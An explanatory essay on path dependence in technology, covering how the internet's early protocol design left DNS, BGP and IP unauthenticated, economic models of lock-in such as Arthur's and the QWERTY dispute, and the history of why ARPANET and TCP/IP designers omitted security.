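# Path dependence in technology: how the internet's early design choices shaped its later security, and what that implies for AI

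## The claim, and the parts of the internet it concerns

The internet is a network of networks run by tens of thousands of organisations, among them phone companies, universities and cloud providers. They exchange data by following protocols, which are shared rules for the format and order of messages. The two central protocols are the Internet Protocol (IP), which handles addressing, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which turns a series of separate packets into a reliable connection. The US Department of Defense funded the research that produced both. Their standard versions date from September 1981, and the ARPANET, the department's research network, switched to them on January 1, 1983 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). Email and most web pages still travel over both protocols.

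A technology is path-dependent when its final form depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. The internet has become a standard example, usually as a warning. The usual account is that its designers left security out, and by the time people wanted it, too much of the world had connected for anyone to change the design.

Timberg (2015) made this claim in *Net of Insecurity*, published in The Washington Post with the subtitle *A Flaw in the Design*. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue briefly that the makers of many early protocols did not have security in mind, so the internet "remains far less secure than it could have been". The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) similarly says that the internet "retains the fundamental structure of its past" and that everything people build on top of it adds new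 weaknesses.

The fullest statement of the four is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state might govern AI. It begins with protocols written for a small, trusted community and moves on to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell student released in 1988. From there it concludes that the flaws had become locked in and "the opportunity to secure the foundational infrastructure had passed", counts today's losses, and ends with advice for AI. That is a lot of ground for one page, and it takes four separate claims to cover it:

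1. Early design choices persist.
2. Those choices cause today's insecurity.
3. A better choice was available at the time.
4. The same holds for AI.

Persistence could be real and the other three claims still false, so each needs its own evidence.

Persistence is the easiest part of the claim to check, since anyone can look at which protocols are running. Engineers standardised IPv6 in 1998 to replace IPv4, and Bucknall and colleagues say it reaches about half of internet users today. This slow adoption is strong evidence that old choices last but weak evidence of insecurity, because IPv4's main defect is a shortage of addresses. The White House strategy still lists slow IPv6 adoption among its pressing concerns.

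To show that the early protocols cause today's insecurity, one has to check whether a different protocol would have stopped actual break-ins. Often it would not have. Krugman, in *Hack Apocalypse Now*, relays Reuters reports that European governments took websites offline after AI tools uncovered old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a great many websites. Those flaws are in software on the server, so a perfectly secure routing system would still have delivered the attack. The evidence in *The California Report* also points largely to flaws outside the protocols. The 1976 article that it cites as an early warning blamed "the complexity and disorganization of most existing operating systems", and the Morris worm got in largely through bugs in mail and user-lookup programs and through guessed passwords. The report's cost figures do not isolate the losses that a better protocol would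 have prevented, and they are also inconsistent. It puts the damage at "millions of dollars annually" and, one sentence later, gives consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing.

The claim that a better choice was available is counterfactual, so it needs evidence on what engineers of the time could build, afford and lawfully publish. It also needs evidence on whether anyone would have adopted the result, which is harder to establish. Testimony is mixed. The historian Bradley Fidler, in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), calls the standard story "not wrong, but it's incomplete". He notes that the Defense Department began designing an encryption system for a parallel network in 1973 and had it working by 1976. Vint Cerf, one of the two designers of TCP/IP,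 doubts that a network with early public-key encryption would have caught on. SC Magazine quotes him as saying that "it would have been too difficult" to use.

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on whether AI shares the features that made the internet hard to change, and the term "AI" covers things as different as published models, software protocols and statutes. Bucknall and colleagues compare the internet only with the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other. *The California Report* draws a lesson for AI policy as a whole, but concedes that developers can test AI systems in isolation and control their release more closely.

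### Terms

The classic example of path dependence is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to keep the typebars from clashing. Other inventors soon built machines without typebars, some with a more sensible layout. But between 1895 and 1905 their makers began offering QWERTY as well, so people today still type on a layout shaped by a problem specific to early typewriters.

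The reason, on David's account, was the **installed base**: the equipment, software and users already committed to a technology. In 1880 this was small, perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States. By the 1890s it included typists who had learned to type by touch, and they faced a high **switching cost**, which is what a user must spend or give up to change from one technology to another. The work of moving years of photographs and contacts to a different make of phone is a switching cost. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because rearranging the keys was cheap and retraining was difficult.

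A **network effect** exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A messaging app is useless with only one user but becomes hard to refuse once the whole family uses it. Suppose everyone in the family would prefer a different app. Anyone who switches alone loses the family conversation, so nobody switches. This is **lock-in**, a state in which each user would lose more than they gain by leaving alone, even if all would gain by leaving together. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, staying is rational for each user unless the gain from the new technology exceeds the switching cost.

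None of this shows that the technology people are stuck with is bad. David believed that QWERTY was, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the accuracy of his whole case. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews the dispute, in which nobody doubts that QWERTY persisted. David himself later argued, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. So a protocol's age alone is not evidence that its designers passed up a better one.

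An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A tenant who props open the street door of an apartment building avoids carrying a key, while his neighbours bear most of the risk of burglary. The White House strategy similarly describes software vendors as shipping products with known weaknesses, disclaiming liability by contract, and leaving their customers to pay for the damage.

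**Retrofit** means adding security to a system already in use. An internet-connected camera that cannot be updated can only be made secure by replacing it. According to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026), manufacturers shipped such devices with passwords fixed at the factory and built-in software that nobody could update, and the attackers behind the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked machines, used them to attack others.

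### One web request, step by step

Suppose a customer types her bank's name into a browser, on an internet with the original protocols and nothing added since.

Her computer first needs the bank's numerical address, because IP cannot deliver data to a name. It sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server that her internet provider usually runs, and the resolver consults the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that turns names into addresses. A root server refers the resolver to the servers for names ending in .com, those refer it to the bank's own name server, and that server supplies the address. Nobody signs these answers, so the resolver cannot verify that they came from the right servers. In the original design, little more than a 16-bit number (65,536 possible values) tied a reply to its question, so a forger who guessed the number and replied first could supply any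 address he chose. Resolvers also store answers for reuse, so one successful forgery can misdirect every customer of that provider until the stored answer expires. The question also travels unencrypted, so anyone along the way can read which site she is looking for.

Once her computer has the address, it splits the request into packets and writes two addresses on each, the destination's and its own. The source address is like the return address on an envelope, because the sender fills it in. IP doesn't check that it is correct, so the bank's server has to assume that a packet came from the address written on it.

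Forging a source address is awkward for anyone who wants an answer, because the replies go to the forged address. TCP also opens each connection with an exchange of numbers, and a forger who cannot see the replies has to guess the right ones. Around the time of the Morris worm, the researcher Steve Bellovin pointed out that the numbers could be easy to guess. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an attacker could then pose as a machine the target trusted and run commands on the target without proving who he was. A forger who only wants to flood a server with traffic doesn't need replies, so these obstacles don't hinder him.

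The packets now cross several autonomous systems, each a network under one operator that decides its own routing. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to learn where to send traffic. The bank's network, or its provider's, announces to its neighbours that it can reach the bank's addresses, and the neighbours add their own identifiers and pass the announcement on. *A survey on securing inter-domain routing* (2021), published by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, likens the result to "a hearsay network". If another network announces the bank's addresses, through a typing error or on purpose, part or all of the bank's traffic may go there instead, because BGP gives neighbouring networks nothing to check the announcement against and they must take it on trust. The customer must also trust every network along the route to pass on her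 packets unread and unaltered. A 2024 government report, quoted in ITPro's *White House outlines plans to finally secure the border gateway protocol*, dates concern about BGP's basic vulnerabilities back more than 25 years.

Finally, the bank's server sends back a page by the same kind of route. Under the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), the web's original protocol, both the page and the password the customer sends to the bank travel as readable data. Her browser cannot check that the page came from the bank or that nobody changed it on the way. The server treats anyone who sends her password as the customer.

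### Keys, signatures and certificates

Security engineers sort such failures by what the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only the intended recipient can read a message, so a network operator who reads the customer's password breaches it. Integrity means that the message arrives unaltered, and the operator breaches it if he inserts text into the bank's page. Authentication means that each side can establish who the other is, and a forged lookup that sends the customer to a copy of the bank's site exploits the lack of it. Flooding the server until it stops responding attacks availability, and encryption does little to prevent this.

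Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the older kind, both parties use the same secret key and have to share it beforehand, which a bank cannot do with every new visitor to its website. Public-key encryption, which researchers first published in the second half of the 1970s, avoids this problem by using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, and nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The calculations are slow, so browser and server use public-key methods to agree on a temporary shared key, then use that key to encrypt the traffic.

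A digital signature uses the key pair in the opposite direction. The owner computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. Signatures provide integrity and authentication but do not keep the message secret. That is enough for directory entries and routing announcements, which are public anyway.

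An impostor can still generate his own key pair and present the public half as the bank's. A certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, guards against this. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose own key is on a list that browser and operating-system makers build into their products. The customer still has to trust that no authority on the list has certified a false key, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any name. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that checks the certificate and encrypts the connection, and web traffic that runs over it is called HTTPS.

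HTTPS also protects the customer against attacks on the earlier steps of her request. If a forged lookup or a false route takes her to an impostor, he cannot show a valid certificate for the bank's name and prove that he holds the matching private key, so her browser displays a warning. Attackers can forge DNS answers and BGP routes as easily as before, but they gain much less by doing so. A flawed protocol can therefore persist while the harm it does shrinks. For the web, at least, it was not too late to add this protection, because the internet's design is layered. As *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) points out, HTTPS sits on top of TCP/IP and left the layers beneath it unchanged.

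This protection is incomplete, because an eavesdropper can usually still see which site the customer is visiting, and a false route can still cut her off from the bank. Certificates also depend on the older layers. Before issuing one, an authority typically asks the applicant to place a particular file on the website or a particular record in DNS, then checks that it is there. The check relies on DNS and BGP, so an attacker who controls either one for a few minutes may obtain a genuine certificate in the bank's name. Authorities now repeat the check from several places on the network, which makes this attack harder.

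## How early adoption turns into lock-in

The family in the messaging example keeps using the same app because everyone is already on it. The economist W. Brian Arthur used a small mathematical model to explain how one technology gets that far ahead and how big a lead it needs. The best-known version of the model appears in his paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

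Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) opens with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no initial preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Traffic is mixed until one side happens to get far enough ahead that the remaining drivers join it, and everyone stays there. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side wins. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the drivers' preferences, and paying individual drivers a little to change sides would probably achieve nothing.

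### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each user picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. A technology's worth to a user is a fixed value, which reflects their personal preference, plus a bonus for every earlier user who chose it.

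Suppose users value their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1:

| | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × (users of A) | 8 + 0.1 × (users of B) |
| User who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × (users of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (users of B) |

While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, everyone picks their favourite. Now suppose that A pulls ahead. Someone who prefers A has even more reason to choose it. Someone who prefers B gives up 2 by choosing A, but gains 0.1 for each user by which A leads. They choose A once

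0.1 × (A's lead) > 2, which means A's lead > 20.

In general, A locks in once its lead exceeds the preference gap divided by the bonus per adopter. Every newcomer then chooses A, even those who prefer B. Each one adds to the lead, which gives the next person who prefers B even less reason to choose it. The example is symmetric, so B locks in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

Until then, A's lead goes up by one when an A-lover arrives and down by one when a B-lover does. The lead is a random walk, like a running score of coin tosses, and will eventually reach 21 in favour of A or B. This takes 441 arrivals (21 × 21) on average, assuming that users who find the two technologies exactly equal stick with their favourite. If A reaches that lead on the 441st arrival, it has 231 users and B has 210. The market is then locked in to A, even though the split is only 52% to 48%.

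Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if A gets 10 users ahead, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about 74%. This advantage comes only from luck in the order users arrive, since A is no better than it was before.

Luck matters less if more people prefer one technology from the start. According to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the mathematics, if 55% of arrivals prefer A and the bonus is 0.1 per adopter, A wins more than 98% of the time. If the bonus is 1 per adopter, A's chance falls to about 65%, because a lead of 3 is enough to end the contest and strong network effects settle the market before most people can express a preference.

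An inferior technology can win in this model without anyone making a mistake. If B-lovers value B at 12 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, a market in which everyone uses B is worth more on average than one in which everyone uses A. B-lovers also hold out longer before switching, so A needs a lead of more than 40 to win, while B still needs a lead of more than 20. Yet A wins 21 times in 62, about a third of the time, because enough A-lovers happen to arrive early.

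Undoing the result is expensive. When A leads by 100, even a B-lover gains 8 more from A than from B, so a subsidy for B must be at least 8 per user to change anyone's choice. The required subsidy grows with each new arrival. Arthur points out that a subsidy large enough to work may swing the whole market to B and drive out A, which makes it hard for a government to keep both technologies in use.

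The result depends on the strong assumptions that users never switch, that they ignore what later users might do, and that nobody owns either technology or can set its price. Arthur also notes that if the bonus levels off as a technology spreads, both technologies can survive. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

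Arthur thought the most common real case differed from his model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to the technology, and better alternatives can't get started. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways, both of which began as sound engineering choices. The usual account of the internet fits this pattern better than it fits his model, since nobody claims that IP won through a lucky run of early users.

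### The QWERTY dispute

Users in Arthur's model choose only once, so they never face switching costs. Those costs are central to David's account of the typewriter. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and from the beginning its teachers adapted it to the QWERTY layout on Remington's machines. After that, typists' training had to match the machines in offices, which David called technical interrelatedness. It produced economies of scale, because each office that bought QWERTY machines made the layout safer to learn, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines safer to buy. The investment in learning was also nearly irreversible. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

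David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early, and on "the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis looked for typing tests that could show whether QWERTY was the wrong system. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reported "virtually no evidence" that it was inferior to its main rival, the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. They repeated the argument for general readers in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996.

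The claim that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself in ten days comes from a 1944 US Navy experiment. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several major libraries for the Navy's report before finding a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts. The Navy had retrained 14 typists, whose average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists who received further training on QWERTY gained 28%.

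But the experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. It also isn't clear how the Navy chose the typists in either group. Dvorak reportedly ran the experiment himself while he owned the patent on the keyboard.

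In the 1950s, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, commissioned another test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. That is more than 100 hours, about twice the 52 hours that Dvorak reported for the Navy typists, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page at MIT. Strong then trained them further alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters respond by accusing the two economists of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

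Strong tested only twenty typists, and he asked a narrower question than David did. He wanted to know whether an office should retrain the typists it already had. If it shouldn't, the reason may simply be that switching is expensive, as someone who believes in lock-in would expect. That result would not show which layout a beginner should learn. Studies of hand and finger movements offer better evidence on that question, and Liebowitz and Margolis report that these studies show differences of only a few percentage points.

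They also dispute the usual history of how QWERTY won. In the 1880s and 1890s, most offices that bought a typewriter had no typists yet, so a maker with a better keyboard could have won their business. Typing contests were common, and QWERTY did not always win. In the popular story, a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 settled QWERTY's superiority. But the following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

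Their argument from computers is weaker. Anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard for free, and few people do. This removes the cost of new hardware, but in David's account the main expense was training typists, and switching layouts still requires that training.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about typing speed. QWERTY is good evidence that an early standard can outlast its original purpose, but it gives little reason to think that anyone is much worse off as a result. The dispute continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching two misconceptions. One of their tests for true path dependence is whether the initial conditions still matter after a long time, which is a stricter test than whether the technology is still around.

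### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists were using the term "path dependence" for three different situations. They illustrated these with the contest between home video formats in which VHS beat Sony's Betamax.

Suppose VHS and Betamax were equally good, and VHS became the standard by chance. The early choice had lasting effects but did no harm. This is first-degree path dependence. Now suppose Betamax would have been better in the long run, but buyers couldn't have known it at the time. People may regret the result, but they chose sensibly given what they knew. This is second-degree path dependence. In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have found out that Betamax was better, and there was a workable way to make it the standard, but VHS still won.

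Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers collect examples of harmless persistence or honest mistakes, which are common, and then draw conclusions that only avoidable errors would support. Saying that the internet's designers passed up a better option is a third-degree claim.

They doubt that the third degree is common, and they argue against one of Arthur's examples. In it, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B. But B's payoff grows faster, and if everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, B is better for all of them once there are more than thirty. A first adopter who considers only the immediate payoff chooses A. Everyone after that does the same, and the market ends up with the worse technology without any bad luck.

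Liebowitz and Margolis object that people can look ahead. They are right that if everyone knows the payoffs and expects a large market, everyone can choose B from the start, and nobody then has a reason to choose A. But if everyone expects the others to choose A, nobody has a reason to choose B, because a lone user of B gets 4. Knowing which technology is better does not help much unless people also expect others to act on it. Arthur found that rational expectations about later users can make lock-in worse.

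Their argument about ownership is stronger. A company that owns B can pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. They work this out for two towns competing for businesses, using Arthur's payoffs and 100 eventual arrivals. The landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting businesses, and the landowner in town B up to 2,090. The landowner in B, the better site, can therefore outbid the other even if town A has an early lead.

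An early lead does not always lock a technology in, as the history of video recorders shows. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours. Buyers cared about recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists VHS as an inferior winner, but Liebowitz and Margolis found that the main technical difference was the size of the cassette, which VHS's makers had made larger to allow longer recordings.

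If no one owns a technology and anyone can use it for free, no company can count on collecting the later gains, so none has much reason to pay people to adopt it early. Arthur built this into his model by assuming that both technologies were open to all.

Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of an avoidable error is also stricter than it looks, because they treat the cost of getting people to agree like any other cost. If organising a joint move to the better technology would cost more than it gained, they don't consider staying put a mistake. This is defensible, but it means that the worst coordination problems, where agreement is hardest to reach, may not count as failures.

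### Rerunning the market

History runs each contest once, so nobody can check whether VHS would win again. In an experiment one can start over with new people.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, reports an experiment on a music site where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard before. Some participants saw what earlier visitors had chosen and others did not. The researchers ran parallel copies of the market so that the same songs could build up different histories. The more strongly people could influence each other, the bigger the hits became and the harder it was to predict which songs would be hits. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

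The music download experiment is good evidence that early choices can snowball, but weaker evidence about lock-in. Participants were following each other's taste. A song doesn't sound better because strangers have downloaded it, and a listener who picks an unpopular one loses nothing, whereas someone who leaves a popular messaging app loses contact with people.

In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had subjects choose between two competing platforms, one of which was inferior by design. The market never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, even when that platform had no competitor for the first third of the market's life. Tyler Cowen, who reported the results on the blog Marginal Revolution in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), took them as a reason to reject David's theory of QWERTY lock-in.

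Tom Bozzo (2009), another economics blogger, read the same paper and objected that the experiment did not contain increasing returns of the kind David described. If so, the subjects never faced David's problem, and their success would be no surprise.

Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment and also found that players moved almost without fail to the better platform. They then raised some of the payoffs that players receive when they fail to settle on a stable outcome together, and this pattern disappeared. Standard game theory predicts that the change should have made little difference, because it did not affect which platform was best for everyone, which was safer for a player unsure of the others, or how much a player could be certain of getting in the worst case. The success of Hossain and Morgan's subjects therefore seems to depend on details of the payoffs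 that real markets may not share. A laboratory experiment also can't reproduce ten years of typing habits or a building full of old equipment.

### Conditions to check

So a worse technology can become locked in, but a head start alone doesn't cause this. Four conditions make lock-in more likely, and one can check whether a particular protocol meets each of them.

1. Network effects are strong compared with the differences between the options. In Arthur's model this ratio determines how small a lead can end the contest. Railways are a clear case: as *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on EH.net, explains, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

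2. Switching is expensive for the people who would have to do it. With QWERTY these were the typists, not the typewriter makers.

3. Nobody can coordinate a move. An owner who expects to profit can pay for one, and a government could move Arthur's drivers to the other side of the road by setting a date. The ARPANET changed protocols on a set date in 1983, when it was still one department's research network.

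4. The old technology and the new one do not work together. If wagons could run on either gauge, a railway could rebuild its tracks without cutting itself off from its neighbours. In the same way, if messages could pass between the two apps, the family could leave the old one a person at a time.

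## Why the first internet protocols did not include security

Arthur thought that most lock-in begins with a choice that made sense at the time. Whether the internet fits that pattern depends on what its designers wanted and which protections they could have built. In 1964, five years before the ARPANET carried its first message, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had already drawn up a plan for a national network that would encrypt everything.

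Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), an issue of a history newsletter, describes Baran's plan to encrypt all messages so that a spy could not pick out the important ones by noticing which were scrambled. The contents would stay encrypted from sender to recipient. The addressing information, which relay stations have to read, would get a weaker, cheaper form of encryption on each hop. The ARPANET's military funders liked Baran's design, but the civilian researchers who built the network left encryption out because they thought it added complexity and served none of their main purposes.

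### A network of colleagues

The ARPANET had 15 nodes in 1971 and 37 in 1973. David Walden, who helped build its packet switches at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), told Xconomy that if anyone at one of the sites had misbehaved, "somebody would have been fired". Steve Crocker, who worked on the original ARPANET team, told SC Magazine (2019) that so few people were involved that an abuser would have been easy to track down. Employers and personal acquaintance provided a kind of security that could not last once strangers joined.

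In January 1972, computer scientists at a University of Colorado seminar debated whether the network should tell a computer who was contacting it, as caller ID does on a telephone. Peter Denning, an operating-systems researcher, wanted this because he could see packets arriving at his machine but couldn't find out who had sent them. He recalls that most people in the room opposed the idea and that the argument for a right to anonymity prevailed.

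Denning believes that identification would have prevented many of today's attacks, but that is hard to judge. If senders had filled in their own names, the names would have been as easy to forge as IP source addresses later were, and in 1972 nobody had yet published a method for digital signatures. Even a reliable name would identify only the machine or account in use, so an attacker who had broken into someone else's computer would send packets under the owner's name.

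### Clark's seven goals

TCP/IP began as the answer to a practical problem. The Defense Department's research agency, called ARPA and later DARPA, had the ARPANET and a separate network that sent packets by radio. It wanted people on the radio network to be able to use the big computers on the ARPANET. David Clark of MIT, who was chief protocol architect of the internet from 1981 to 1989, later wrote down what the designers had been aiming for. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, put joining up existing networks above everything else, followed by seven further goals in order of importance:

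1. Communication continues when networks or gateways (now called routers) fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service, such as file transfer and live speech.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

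Clark's list of goals does not include security. The last goal is accountability, by which he meant something close to bookkeeping, or measuring who uses how much of the network. He explained that an army at war cares more about getting equipment into service than about recording its use, whereas the designers of a commercial network would put accountability near the top. Better records might also have helped to trace attackers, but he did not give that as his reason for wanting them.

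When Clark added comments to the paper in 2013, he noticed that it contained no hint that someone might cause the failures in the first goal on purpose, even though a military network has enemies. He found it "somewhat odd" that the word "security" had not come up. He had already put security first in a list of requirements for a new internet that he drew up around 2008.

The order of the goals mattered because the higher ones shaped the design in ways that made security harder. Two computers exchanging data need a record of which packets have arrived. The designers kept that record in the two computers rather than in the gateways, where a failure might have erased it. A connection could therefore survive the loss of any number of gateways as long as some route remained. Clark called this fate-sharing because the record is lost only if the computer using it is lost too.

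The gateways kept no records of the conversations passing through them, so the network relied on the computers at the ends to behave. In his 2013 comments, Clark wrote that a network without such records has few ways to discipline a computer that misbehaves. The designers had seen this problem by 1988 but had "no view as to how to think about it". They had tolerated it earlier because the first experiments involved only a few versions of the software, which they could control.

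The third goal also discouraged built-in security. To join the internet, a network was required only to carry packets of perhaps 100 bytes, deliver them reasonably reliably and have some form of addressing. Any compulsory security feature would have made joining harder, and someone would have had to build it again for each kind of network.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made the best-known case for keeping the network simple. They argued that some jobs can only be done completely by the programs at the two ends of a connection. Having the network do such a job too can save time, but the programs still have to do it themselves.

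The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and the second computer reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. An error can occur at any of these steps, and a perfectly reliable network would prevent only the errors that happen in transit. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving program must read the finished file back from the disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. If the checksums differ, the computers repeat the transfer.

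Programmers at MIT learned this from experience. One of the university's networks checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so the programmers assumed their data was safe. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, the errors damaged some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

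The argument allows some checking inside the network. If each packet has a 1% chance of being lost, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Recovering lost packets along the way is then much faster than resending the whole file.

Saltzer and colleagues gave three reasons for applying the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, users have to trust it with the keys. The network also decrypts the data before handing it to the receiving program, which leaves the data exposed inside the receiving computer. And the program still has to check that the message is authentic. A program that does its own encryption solves all three problems. The only use they still saw for encryption by the network was to stop careless or dishonest users from sending secrets in readable form, and for that every computer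 could share a single key.

By this reasoning, encryption belonged in the applications, and HTTPS later followed the same plan. But developers of early applications did not have to encrypt anything. Clark told SC Magazine that the designers had no control over what application writers would do and "underappreciated how important application design was to security".

The end-to-end argument also does not justify leaving routing messages or source addresses unprotected. A program at the end of a connection can check that a file is intact, but it cannot check whether a distant network was entitled to announce a route. The written argument did not cause the original omission either, because Saltzer's draft of *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* dates from April 1980, when the main design of TCP/IP was already in place. Clark thinks the idea existed before it had a name, however.

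### Encryption at the edge of the ARPANET

Meanwhile the Defense Department was paying for encryption on the ARPANET itself. BBN developed an encryption device, the Private Line Interface (PLI), around 1973, according to a notice for *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), by the historians Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler. Fidler dates the working system to 1976, and BBN was still reporting on its development that November in *Private line interface development. Packet network security* (1976).

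A PLI sat between a computer and the network. It encrypted what the computer sent, the ARPANET's ordinary packet switches carried the encrypted data, and a second PLI with a matching key decrypted it before it reached the receiving computer. The switches still had to read the delivery address, so an eavesdropper could see who was communicating with whom, but not what they sent. In an email that Ricker forwarded to a mailing list for internet historians (*Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, 2018), Vint Cerf recalled that the devices could carry traffic classified at least as high as Top Secret. Military users could therefore keep the contents of their messages secret on a network they shared with universities, without the universities having to change anything.

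Cerf calls this end-to-end encryption. DuPont and Fidler prefer "edge cryptography", because the data travelled unencrypted between the PLI and the computer. This gap is the second weakness on Saltzer and colleagues' list, but it mattered less on a guarded military site, where everyone with access to the computer might have clearance.

The other limitation was that a central authority decided who received keys and when to change them. Keyed In points out that an army can run such a system but a network with no central management cannot. The PLI's successors kept this arrangement. They included versions for TCP/IP and, in the 1980s, Blacker, a National Security Agency (NSA) system that encrypted packets between military computers and issued their keys from a central server.

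The PLI may also have helped keep the ARPANET going. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's communications, was reluctant to take over a research network with civilian users and no security. *Eyes on the Internet* (Belin, 2015) quotes a history of DARPA that lists the PLI among the factors that affected the agency's decision to accept the network.

By the early 1980s the network had grown enough to worry the military. In 1982 defence officials considered using the government's published Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified traffic and physically separating classified from unclassified networks. In 1983, the year the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the armed forces moved their computers off it. Their unclassified traffic went to a new network called MILNET, and their classified traffic went to others. The military had the greatest need for security and the budget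 to pay for it, but it now had less reason to improve the network that the universities were using.

### Weighing the explanations

Fidler bases his view that the trust story is incomplete on this military work. One department was paying for both an open network and encryption, so naivety alone cannot explain why the network stayed open. "You had a lot of people doing security work," he told Xconomy, but nobody was applying it to the civilian internet.

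The people who were there offer several other reasons, each of which explains the lack of some protections better than the lack of others. They are also recalling decisions made decades earlier. Clark told SC Magazine that the designers thought about security "a lot", but in his 2013 comments he had trouble reconstructing why his own paper never mentioned it.

Trust explains the lack of security well for the ARPANET's first few years, but less well for the late 1970s. Around then, Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI International, met a colonel who was eager for the military to use email, and changed the colonel's mind by showing him how easy email was to forge. By that time, at least some of the people developing TCP/IP knew that a message might not come from the person named as its sender.

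Alex McKenzie, who worked with Walden at BBN, told Xconomy that the team thought it was building a prototype and that "surely, another one would come along later that would learn from our mistakes." This explains the protocols of 1969 well, but not TCP/IP, which replaced them and by 1988 was a Defense Department standard in wide commercial use. TCP/IP's designers learned a great deal from the ARPANET about reliability, but much less about attackers.

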